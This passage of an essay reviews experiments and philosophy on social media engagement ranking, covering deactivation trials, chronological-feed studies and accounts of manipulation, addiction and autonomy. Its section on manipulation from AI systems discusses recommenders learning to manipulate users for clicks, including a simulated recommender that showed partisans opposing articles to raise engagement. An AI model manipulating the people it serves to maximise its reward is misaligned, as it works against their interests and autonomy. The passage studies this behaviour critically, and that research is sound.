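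These answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a student rates a month at 0 if nobody has the app, −10 if everyone has it, and −60 if she is the only person without it. She would demand 50 to quit by herself, which would take her from −10 to −60, but would pay up to 10 for everyone to quit, which would take her from −10 to 0. An economist who saw only the first answer would record a benefit of 50 from the app, even though the student is worse off than if nobody had it.

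Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which active users would prefer that the product did not exist, but each still has a reason to use it. The usual measure of a product's value to consumers doesn't detect the trap because it holds everyone else's use fixed. A student's continued use shows that staying is better for her than being left out, but not that she is better off than if the app had never existed.

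The argument is limited because students can only guess what a campus without TikTok would be like. They also disagree. Only about a third of active TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with over half of active Instagram users. The average can still be negative if those who want TikTok gone feel strongly enough. College students' social lives are also unusually likely to depend on what everyone around them uses.

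If social media is a trap of this kind, deactivation experiments may underestimate how much users would benefit from leaving together. When researchers pay a person to leave Facebook, the people around them still organise parties on it, so that person may miss invitations.

### Project Mercury

Meta began its own deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief from American school districts suing Meta and other platforms, describes it. In late 2019, Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month. It would work with the measurement company Nielsen and combine surveys with records from the apps and participants' phones.

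In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the school districts, Meta then halted the project and never published the results. The districts quote an employee who worried that this would look like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta said it halted the project because negative media coverage of the company had biased participants' answers. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, asked internally whether that could explain the whole effect.

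A Meta spokesman has since said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Andy Stone, Meta's communications director, wrote that people who believed Facebook was bad for them had felt better when they stopped using it. According to Fast Company, he agreed that public deactivation studies had found the same, but argued that "it doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

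The brief doesn't give the pilot's number of participants or the size of the effect, and its quotations were chosen to win a case. The pilot therefore adds little to the published evidence on how much people benefit from leaving, and matters more as evidence of what Meta knew.

Stone's objection is reasonable, and it applies to the published trials too. Unlike patients in a blinded drug trial, people who leave Facebook know they have left, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. In the 2020 election trial, the comparison group also left for a week, partly to reduce this problem, but the researchers accept that they can't rule it out. If expectations inflated the results, the true effect could be even smaller than 0.06 standard deviations.

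But Stone goes too far in concluding that such a study shows nothing, because some people may believe that Facebook is bad for them after noticing how they feel when they have used it. His objection is also weaker against the self-limit experiment, where the main evidence is how long people spent on their phones and what they would pay for the limits, rather than how they said they felt.

### How large is the harm?

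Sceptics can accept all of these results and still think that critics of social media exaggerate. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments on reducing social media use and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. He concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that cutting social media use would improve adolescents' mental health. His average is almost identical to the 0.09 from the 2018 Facebook trial, so the dispute is partly about whether an effect of this size is real and whether it is large enough to matter.

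Haidt and Rausch, who describe their review as "the case for the prosecution", reply that Ferguson mixed very different experiments. In a reanalysis of his data, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse by 0.175 standard deviations, and longer breaks made them feel better by 0.156. People might miss an app for a few days before they benefit from leaving it. However, a split that researchers choose after seeing the results is weaker evidence than one they planned.

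Haidt and Rausch also cite an analysis of 32 trials, with an average of about 173 participants each (5,544 in total), which found improvements of 0.19 standard deviations for depression, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.22 for well-being. Small trials often give exaggerated results, because journals are more likely to publish them when the effect looks large. Estimates from the seven earlier experiments that the election researchers reviewed ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, and the lowest and highest both came from trials with about 150 people or fewer. But the small trials may have found larger effects partly because some restricted all social media, whereas the election trial removed only one app and compared people with others who had also taken a week off.

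Studies that compare heavy and light users are less informative than experiments, because unhappiness may lead people to use social media more. A review of 226 such studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Haidt and Rausch point out that the same review found correlations of 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that studies following young people over time point to unhappiness leading to heavier use, but Haidt and Rausch say that the three studies she cites don't support her.

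In the election trial, Allcott and colleagues also applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own participants. The resulting estimates differed unpredictably from the experimental ones and sometimes had the wrong sign. This weakens correlational evidence, whether it suggests that social media harms users or that it doesn't.

People disagree most about social media's effects on adolescents, but the large trials provide the least evidence about them, because all the participants in the election and self-limit studies were adults. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suspect that teenagers have more trouble with self-control but may also gain more from social media. The closest randomised evidence that Haidt and Rausch describe in detail comes from a trial of 220 Americans aged 17 to 25. Those who cut their use to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious than the comparison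 group and slept better. The researchers deliberately chose people who were already distressed, so the result may not apply to a typical fourteen-year-old.

Even a small average effect could matter across millions of people. Haidt and Rausch estimate that if young adults cut back on social media for two weeks, the rate of clinical depression would fall by about a third. They assume a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which about 7.7% of people score below 41, the threshold for probable depression. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points, the share below 41 would fall to 5%.

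The result depends heavily on the size of the effect. With the election trial's Facebook estimate of 0.060, the share would fall only to 6.8%, a reduction of about a ninth. The calculation also assumes that everyone benefits equally. The fall could be larger if the people closest to depression benefited most, or smaller if they depended on friends they had met online.

Average scores can also miss severe harm to a minority. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous week. They can know this was bad for them without evidence from an experiment.

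Haidt and Rausch argue that policymakers should act if social media is probably unsafe, because delaying access until 16 would do teenagers little harm even if it turned out to be safe. This is more plausible for teenagers with friends nearby than for those whose only friends are online. In a survey they cite, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it helped them feel accepted or supported.

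### Leaving a platform is not leaving its ranking

None of these experiments isolates the effect of engagement ranking, because people who leave a platform lose everything else on it too. The self-limit experiment also covered web browsers, which don't rank posts.

A social network can apparently do harm without a ranked feed. Allcott and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's gradual introduction to American colleges in 2004 and 2005, which found that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This effect is about 40% larger than the improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020. Facebook had no news feed when it reached those colleges, so part of the harm now attributed to algorithms may come from users comparing themselves with their classmates.

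In the Instagram trial, people who left the platform moved essentially all the time they saved to other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, so the trial mostly compares Instagram with other platforms that also rank by engagement. If such ranking were equally harmful on all of them, the trial could miss that harm entirely.

Young people's regrets about platforms don't closely match which ones use recommender systems either. In a survey by Haidt, Rausch and the Harris Poll, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished that TikTok had never been invented, but only 15% said the same of YouTube and 17% of Netflix, though all three use recommender systems. The difference could come from how the platforms rank videos, how long the videos are or what people go there to do. Only a trial that changes just the ranking can separate these explanations.

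## What experiments on the ranking itself show

An experiment that tested ranking alone would show similar people the same available posts in different orders and change nothing else in the app. Real experiments only approximate this. When a user on X switches from the "For You" feed to the chronological one, the order changes and the posts the algorithm had added from strangers disappear. The people this user follows still write for an audience that sees ranked feeds, so even a chronological feed contains posts that exist partly because of ranking.

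### One person's tweets in three orders

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared three feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and reported which emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

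The researchers used the last of these answers to build a third feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty collected.

The table gives the differences between Twitter's ranking and chronological order, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the authors expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the readers felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
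| How much readers wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side. Milli and colleagues had expected ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, since platforms keep the features that bring users back. Readers felt slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, so Twitter's ranking seems to have favoured tweets that provoked strong feelings of every kind.

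The bottom row bears most directly on whether engagement diverges from users' interests. In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the ranked feed than on the chronological one and said they wanted its tweets slightly more, so their behaviour matched their answers for tweets in general. It did not match for political tweets, because the ranking selected ones that people said they wanted less than those in the chronological feed.

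The feed built from people's answers was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers apparently object to political abuse mainly when it targets their own side. The feed was chosen from only twenty tweets, about half of which Twitter's ranking had already picked. A platform has far more tweets to choose from, so it could perhaps do better.

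The study measured these feelings at only one point in time, so it can't show whether any of them lasted. Rating twenty tweets in a survey is also different from scrolling past them.

### Switching the ranking off

During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, while a comparison group kept the ordinary ranking (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The study was part of the same project between Meta and outside academics as the 2020 deactivation trial.

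People on the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that the comparison group spent 73% more time per day than the average American user and the chronological group 37% more, a ratio of 0.79 (1.37 ÷ 1.73). Some of the lost time went to competitors. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that the chronological group spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

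In the chronological feed on Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43%, from about 3.2% of what participants saw, but posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from 2.6%. Facebook's ranking probably pushed such sources down, which a feed sorted by date can't do.

None of this detectably changed people's political attitudes. After three months, the two groups were equally polarised on the issues, disliked the other party equally and knew about as much about politics. Other experiments in the same project gave similar results. When researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, people saw less political news and knew less about the news, but were no less polarised. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes an experiment on 23,377 users that cut posts from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third. The change had no measurable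 effect on any of the eight attitudes studied.

Three months may have been too short. As Iyer notes, participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds and could pass on what they saw there.

### Switching the ranking on

Another possible reason for the lack of effects on Facebook is that participants had used ranked feeds for years. If ranking had already changed their views, removing it might not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend seven weeks on either the "For You" feed or the chronological one, chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

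Switching the algorithm on moved people's political views to the right. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who moved to "For You" called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't move. Those who moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all the questions about policy and current events, their views shifted 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these views, although that part of the experiment had three times as many participants.

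Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from whom people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, "For You" contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. People who switched to "For You" began to follow conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A user who then turned the algorithm off would still see posts from the accounts it had led them to follow.

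That explanation isn't certain. People who choose a chronological feed are older and better educated on average, and they may react differently to the same posts. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but they couldn't adjust for personality. Also, many chronological users had presumably seen ranked feeds before.

The experiment comes closer than any simulation to demonstrating a preference shift, because what X showed people changed which policies they wanted the government to prioritise. But it tested X's algorithm as a whole, including anything its owner may have added to favour one side, so it doesn't establish that ranking by engagement caused the change. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content long before Elon Musk bought the company. The experiment also doesn't show that the change was bad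 for anyone, since people often move towards a position after reading more arguments for it, and some of them are right to do so.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed the order of people's feeds and little else. A browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed before it appeared on screen. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension moved every flagged post far down the feed for a random half of the 727 users. The reordering lasted seven days, during the 2024 election campaign.

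The experiment moved flagged posts further down people's feeds. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University. In practice, moving the posts down had nearly the same effect as removing them, because the feed never ends and few users scroll far enough to reach them. Flagged posts had made up 10.6% of people's feeds, and moving them down cut the number that people saw by 91%.

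Afterwards, the people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated supporters of the other party 2.1 points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). In a parallel experiment on 529 people, the extension inserted extra hostile posts at random places in the feed, and ratings fell by 2.5 points. This experiment is a less clean test of order, because the extra posts came from other participants' feeds. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each change equals about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. That comparison makes a change of about two points in a hundred sound large because the national figure moves slowly.

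In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported feeling about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. The day after the experiment ended, they also reported their emotions over the past week, and those reports showed no significant difference.

The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and infer that platforms could make this change with little loss of engagement. The evidence for that is weak. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the comparison group. This difference of about a sixth could easily be chance in a sample of this size, but it would matter a great deal to a platform if it were real.

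They also found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than milder ones, which seems to contradict the idea that ranking by engagement rewards hostility. However, participants could engage only with posts that X's algorithm had already selected for them, and a mild post might have needed other appealing qualities to be selected.

### Which effects appeared, and for how long

| Change to the feed | Length | Use of the platform | Dislike of the other party |
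|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking off, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Fell | No detectable change |
| Ranking on, X | 7 weeks | Rose | No detectable change |
| Ranking off, X | 7 weeks | No clear change | No detectable change |
| Hostile posts moved down, X | 7 days | No clear change | Fell |

Surprisingly, only the shortest experiment changed how people felt about the other party, probably because it reduced hostile posts far more. Facebook's chronological feed removed between one and two uncivil posts in every hundred and added political ones. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly ten hostile posts in every hundred, from the feeds of people they had selected because those feeds contained politics. The two studies defined bad posts differently, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. Piccardi and colleagues might also have found that the effect had faded if they had measured it after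 three months.

Opinions about events in the news seem easier to change than party loyalty. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in participants' opinions over seven weeks but none in their party loyalty. The Facebook study focused on broader attitudes, so it may have missed smaller changes of opinion.

These experiments provide much less evidence on whether ranking makes people's lives worse. Gauthier and colleagues measured life satisfaction and found no significant effect from switching the algorithm on or off. For people who switched it off, their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 standard deviations better to 0.05 worse. Seven weeks without ranking is therefore unlikely to have helped X users as much as leaving Facebook helped people in the 2020 deactivation trial, where the gain was 0.06, although the two studies' questions differed. For people who switched it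 on, the interval runs from about 0.04 better to 0.10 worse, so a harm of 0.06 is still possible.

### One video in four hundred

All of these experiments study how users respond when researchers change the ranking, but the software also learns from those responses. The sleep-reminder campaign reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* shows how much this can matter.

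In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms recorded 28 celebrities telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For a randomly chosen tenth of its users, it raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost stopped once a user received one reminder. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most 0.25% of a day's recommendations. Most users in the boosted group never saw a reminder.

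During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% in the boosted group and total use rose by 2.18%. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1% higher for six weeks after the boost ended. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The researchers attribute this to a wrong estimate that the system had been stuck with. Suppose it predicts that a man will watch car videos for 10 seconds and celebrity videos for 5, when he would actually watch celebrity videos for 20. It will keep showing him cars and never collect the data that would correct its mistake. If the boost then puts a celebrity video in his feed and he watches to the end, the estimate for celebrity videos rises above 10 seconds, and they keep appearing without the boost. He watches more of them, which gives the system more evidence, and he spends more time watching overall.

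The changes in people's feeds fit this account fairly well. After the campaign, the system recommended more videos about games, anime and sport, which tend to appeal to people who like celebrity videos, and fewer about cars and farming. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking didn't control, stayed the same, as did total use among people who never opened the app in the small hours.

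However, the estimates imply that a single clip of under 30 seconds raised late-night use by 93% among the people who saw it because of the boost, which is hard to believe without a replication. The theory predicts the biggest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also can't completely rule out that a friendly message from a celebrity made people fonder of the app.

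If the explanation is right, the campaign uncovered a taste users already had rather than creating a new one. It would also mean that a platform can't predict the effect of a small change to its feed only from how people react to the change itself, because the system's later recommendations are part of the effect. A week-long test would miss most of those recommendations.

### Did users choose this anyway?

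A defender of the platforms can accept most of this evidence and reply that critics are blaming the algorithm for what people want. For example, someone whose feed is full of angry activists probably followed some angry activists.

The reply to critics is strongest for YouTube. Research summarised by Milli and colleagues found that people often reach extreme channels there through their own subscriptions and through links on other websites, whereas critics had earlier argued that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extremist videos. Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of YouTube have found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a system shows people ever more of what they already agree with. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* (2023) concludes that echo chambers are smaller online than offline.

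Researchers test YouTube in two main ways. Some record what real people watch and how they reached each video. This captures real choices, but a click on a recommended video depends on both the recommendation and the person's taste. Others use automated accounts, or bots, that watch a set list of videos and then pick recommendations by a fixed rule. Because the rule is fixed, a change in what a bot sees must come from YouTube or its supply of videos. But a bot that always clicks on the top suggestion may reach videos that few people would, so this method measures what YouTube recommends without showing which recommendations viewers would follow.

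Users' choices explain only part of the pattern on Twitter. Milli and colleagues compared each person's ranked feed with recent tweets from accounts that person followed, so a taste for angry accounts can't by itself explain the extra anger. The political tweets that Twitter added were also ones that users said they wanted less. But ranking tweets by users' own answers still left attacks on their opponents in the feed, so a critic who objects to those attacks is also objecting to what users ask for.

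The list of accounts a person follows is a poor measure of what they would have chosen without the algorithm. Suppose a woman follows an activist in July because "For You" kept showing her his posts. In September his posts appear in her chronological feed, and researchers using Milli and colleagues' method would count them as her own choice. Comparisons with a chronological feed can therefore understate ranking's effect over time. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, however, "For You" showed more conservative posts to Democrats too, and their views hardly changed. The shift came from Republicans and independents, who were presumably readier to agree.

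## Whether engagement ranking manipulates, addicts or undermines autonomy

Ranking can change what people do without wronging them, just as a newspaper editor can by choosing what goes on the front page. Critics who think feeds do wrong their users usually say that they manipulate people, addict them or undermine their autonomy. These are separate accusations. A guilt trip can manipulate someone without addicting them, and a smoker who knows exactly what cigarettes do can still be addicted.

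### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) offers a widely used definition of manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decisions. It contrasts this with persuasion, which openly offers people reasons or incentives, and with coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as guilt or a bias in reasoning, but the definition requires only that the influence is hidden and that the manipulator intends it to be.

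Suppose you love martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who openly tempt you with martinis aren't manipulating you, because you can see what they are doing. But if other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, they are manipulating you, even if you stay sober and are glad you did.

To show that a feed manipulates people in this sense, a critic has to show that it influences them, that the influence is hidden, and that someone meant to hide it. Experiments on ranking support the claim that feeds influence people, but it is less clear that the influence is hidden. For Susser and colleagues, an influence can be open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet is open because a smoker can guess roughly why it is there. It would be a hidden influence if the alcohol industry had secretly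 paid for it to turn smokers into drinkers.

By that standard, most adults roughly understand that TikTok shows them videos they will probably watch so that they stay and see advertisements. Susser and colleagues reach a similar verdict on Uber, which queues a driver's next ride before the current one ends, much as Netflix queues the next episode. They think this may be objectionable for other reasons but is not obviously manipulative, because drivers understand what is happening.

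Some influences would be much harder to notice. A Facebook document leaked in 2017 described identifying when teenagers as young as 14 felt "stressed", "anxious" or "a failure". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. If it had, Susser and colleagues would call that clearly manipulative, since few teenagers would know why an advertisement had appeared at that moment. A system trained on engagement might learn the same timing without anyone designing it to. That influence would also be hidden from users, but it would not meet Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation because nobody would have hidden it deliberately.

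### Whose intention?

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) considers whether the missing intention could belong to the company, its employees or the algorithm, and finds problems with each. Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions of their own, and companies control their public statements too carefully for these to be good evidence. Employees may each work on a small part of the system without foreseeing the overall result. Whether algorithms have intentions is even more controversial. X is a difficult case for the critic because it publishes its ranking formula, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to conceal it. Even so, few users could explain why they saw a particular post.

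There is some evidence of intent. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said its creators knew they were making something to "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology". Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, thinks this intention is tenuously linked to the effect on any particular user. Parker was also talking about the whole product, and someone can design an app to be hard to put down without intending any particular order of posts.

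Another response is to infer the intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing an intention to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the purpose of the product or its foreseeable effects. But a company that should have foreseen a harm and didn't is negligent, which is different from being manipulative.

Manipulation may not require intentions. Graff imagines Alice, who scrolls through photos of her friends at parties and grows unhappy about her evenings at home. The site then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, because its algorithm has learned that people like her click at such moments. If her friend Brandon had happened to message her about the same concert just then, her decision might have been equally rash, but Brandon would not have manipulated her.

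Pepp and colleagues, whose proposal Graff discusses, explain the difference without referring to anyone's state of mind. On their view, an influence is manipulation only if its tendency to have that effect helps explain why it occurs. Brandon would have sent his message anyway, whereas the site shows the advertisement because such timing brings clicks. Graff objects that usually nobody can explain why a neural network produced a given output. This makes it difficult to judge a single advertisement, but it matters less for judging the system as a whole, because engineers trained the system to get clicks.

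### Intent in the software

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) look for manipulation in the system's own behaviour. They describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include, without settling on one definition.

| Feature | Meaning | Does an engagement feed have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people increases the system's reward in training | Yes |
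| Intent | The system can be understood as planning how its influence will serve its objective | Depends on the effect |
| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Partly |
| Harm | People would have been better off overall without the influence | Disputed |

They use "intent" without implying that software has a mind. Under one test they describe, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. X's ranking system arguably passes this test for replies. It could have shown another post, it predicts whether the user will reply, it records whether they do, and replies raise the score. But it doesn't predict whether the user will be angrier in a month, so under this test it can't intend that. The simulated recommender that showed partisans opposing articles to get more clicks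 later comes much closer to intending a change in the user.

Whether engagement ranking harms users depends on what it is compared with. A user might be better off with TikTok's ranking than with a random feed, but worse off than with no app at all.

Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as a probable requirement of manipulation, and say that people who know about an influence but don't accept it are being coerced. That seems wrong for feeds, because someone who resents autoplay still has other options, such as closing the app. They conclude that we can't rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

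### Manipulation as indifference to reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation needn't be hidden. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works but still begins to doubt her decision. In another example, a man openly drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, hoping that a relapse will cost her a promotion they both want. Klenk calls both cases manipulation. Susser and colleagues also discuss the alcoholic, and say that if she can resist the temptation but gives in, she has acted on bad reasons.

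Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who tries to make a person do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method used reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. He first called such influence "careless" but later preferred "indifferent", because manipulators often plan very carefully. He also changed the definition to require a function instead of an aim, so that a system can manipulate people even if nobody intends it to. YouTube's "watch next" feature meets this definition because it selects videos that will keep people watching, regardless of whether the videos give them a good reason to watch.

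This definition makes it easy to show that engagement feeds manipulate people, but harder to show that this is wrong. Klenk doesn't regard manipulation as wrong in itself. Under his definition, a father who turns putting on coats into a race is manipulating his children, because he chose the game for its effectiveness and not to teach them about the cold. Klenk acknowledges that the definition could apply to too many AI systems. A critic who adopts it still needs a separate argument that a feed's indifference is worse than the father's.

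### Addiction, habit and self-control

A habit is something people do on cue with little thought, such as opening Instagram at a bus stop. In a failure of self-control, they do more of something than they planned or would want on reflection. Clinical addiction is more demanding. The psychologist Mark Griffiths lists six signs:

- the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour;
- it gives them a high or relieves stress;
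- they need more and more of it for the same effect;
- they suffer when they can't do it;
- it causes conflict with others or within themselves;
- they relapse after trying to stop.

A woman who watches TikTok until eleven, later than she intended, has lost control of one evening. If she opens the app every night without thinking, she has a habit. Neither shows that she is addicted. Despite its title, *Digital addiction*, an economics study of self-imposed time limits, mainly estimates habit and self-control, not how many people are clinically addicted.

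Bhargava and Velasquez (2021), in *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, make the most developed moral argument from addiction. They contend that companies make social media addictive by delivering rewards unpredictably, as slot machines do, by exploiting people's desire for approval, and by removing natural stopping points. They argue that addicting users is wrong for three reasons. It harms users, and the benefits don't justify the harm because people could have those benefits without the addiction. It demeans users because they supply the data that companies use to addict them. It also exploits them, because the internet has such a large and legitimate place in people's lives that a student can't stay off it as easily as a gambler can stay away from casinos.

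The evidence on how many people are addicted is poor. Bhargava and Velasquez cite a survey in which 59% of 313 American users felt addicted to social media. Studies using addiction questionnaires found rates of 8.6% in a group of young Peruvians, 12% among Chinese college students and 36.9% among Indian students. Much of this variation may come from differences between the questionnaires. When Bhargava and Velasquez wrote, the American Psychiatric Association recognised gambling as an addiction but had not classified excessive internet use as one.

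Much of their argument holds even if feeds aren't addictive. If a feed only keeps people up later than they planned, the company is still using people's own data to work against their plans, and people still can't easily avoid the internet. The claim about benefits is more doubtful, because some of what makes a video hard to stop watching may also make it better. The argument also applies more directly to the interface than to ranking, which contributes mainly by choosing which rewards appear and when.

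Some people object that talk of addiction turns heavy use into an illness. An essay published by the Prindle Institute describes fears about technology and addiction as a symptom of people's deeper difficulty in relating to others and finding their place in the world. It also warns that the language of addiction invites the state to take over people's choices. If a lonely boy scrolls all night, treating his phone use as the disorder could mean overlooking his loneliness. Some of Griffiths's signs of addiction also fit harmless enthusiasms. A keen runner may think about running all day, need longer runs for the same high and feel miserable when an injury stops them from running.

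This is a good reason not to diagnose people from their screen time, but it doesn't show that nobody is addicted. Nor does a user's loneliness excuse the company, just as a customer's loneliness doesn't excuse a bar that keeps serving him when he is drunk. Lawson reports in *Simone Weil, the attention economy, and the annihilation of autonomy* that jurors in California found Meta and Google legally responsible for helping to addict a young woman to their apps when she was a child. The verdict concerns one user, so it doesn't show how common addiction is.

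### Autonomy

Personal autonomy is the capacity to make one's own choices and shape one's own life. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) distinguishes this capacity from the right to be treated as someone who has it. A website that runs a misleading campaign violates that right even if experienced users are not deceived. A feed could likewise violate it by treating people merely as sources of watch time, even if it does not control them.

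Graff proposes two conditions for autonomy. People must be able to act on good reasons, and their choices must fit reasonably well with their broader plans. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French, but a site keeps recommending concerts to her when she feels insecure about staying in. She may have a good reason to go to each one, but together they take up the evenings she had set aside for French.

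Graff argues that an online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the company could refrain from it. This account does not depend on intent or on proof that any particular user lost autonomy. Similarly, someone who exposes tenants to asbestos wrongs them whether or not they develop cancer. But scientists have measured the risk from asbestos, while for feeds Graff offers mostly illustrative examples and leaves a fuller review of the evidence to later work. People's plans also fail for many reasons offline, so the argument requires feeds to make such failures substantially more common.

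### Feeds and the authentic self

Brown makes a related argument about authenticity, which he divides into acting on desires one endorses and understanding oneself. Feeds learn mainly from behaviour, which is poor evidence of what people endorse, and Brown concludes that recommender systems pull people away from their endorsed desires "by design". This argument has a gap, because a system that can't tell which desires a user endorses will sometimes serve the wrong ones but could also serve the right ones by luck. To show that it pulls people away from the desires they endorse, Brown needs a mechanism like the one in the models where engineers lengthen sessions by making content more moreish.

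Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. He imagines Hao, a married bisexual man whose attraction to men has faded into the background of his life. When his feed fills with LGBTQ+ content, Hao begins to think about what being bisexual means to him. The philosopher Casey Doyle worries that people who let algorithms tell them what they think or want stop deciding it for themselves. Brown replies that Hao treats the feed as raising a question he must answer himself, rather than simply believing it.

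The feed can also lead users to ask the wrong question about themselves. Farah, another of Brown's characters, considers herself a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and sees less of her family to correct this. But she may be seeing the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. An explanation of why the posts appeared could have prevented this mistake.

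The philosophers Mark Alfano, J. Adam Carter and Marc Cheong use the term *technological seduction* for how technology can lead people towards new ideas while they seem to be finding their own way. In the "bottom-up" form, software uses data from many people to guide one person. For example, YouTube might recommend a video about a vaccine conspiracy to a man who watches fitness videos, because other fitness fans watched it. He clicks, similar videos follow, and every step looks like his own choice. If he comes to endorse the conspiracy theory, a test of autonomy based on endorsement won't detect a problem. Graff's requirement that people can act on good reasons might detect one, because a false claim gives him no good reason to refuse a vaccine.

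Seduction plausibly explains how YouTube could mislead someone, but it doesn't show how often it does, and people often reach extreme channels by other routes. The same process can also lead to something worthwhile, as when YouTube introduced Cristos Goodrow's son to explanations of linear algebra.

Good recommendations may make people more autonomous. Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that nobody has the time or attention to compare every option, so software that removes irrelevant ones can help people act on their own goals. They also warn against comparing users with an imaginary person whom nothing influences, since psychologists have found that surroundings affect even choices that people consider their own. This defence works best when the user supplies the goal. A runner who asks for a training plan gets help with something she has decided to do, but a feed that maximises watch time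 helps her only when pursuing her goals also keeps her watching.

### Five comparisons

| | Hidden influence? | Indifferent to reasons? | Addictive? | Threat to autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
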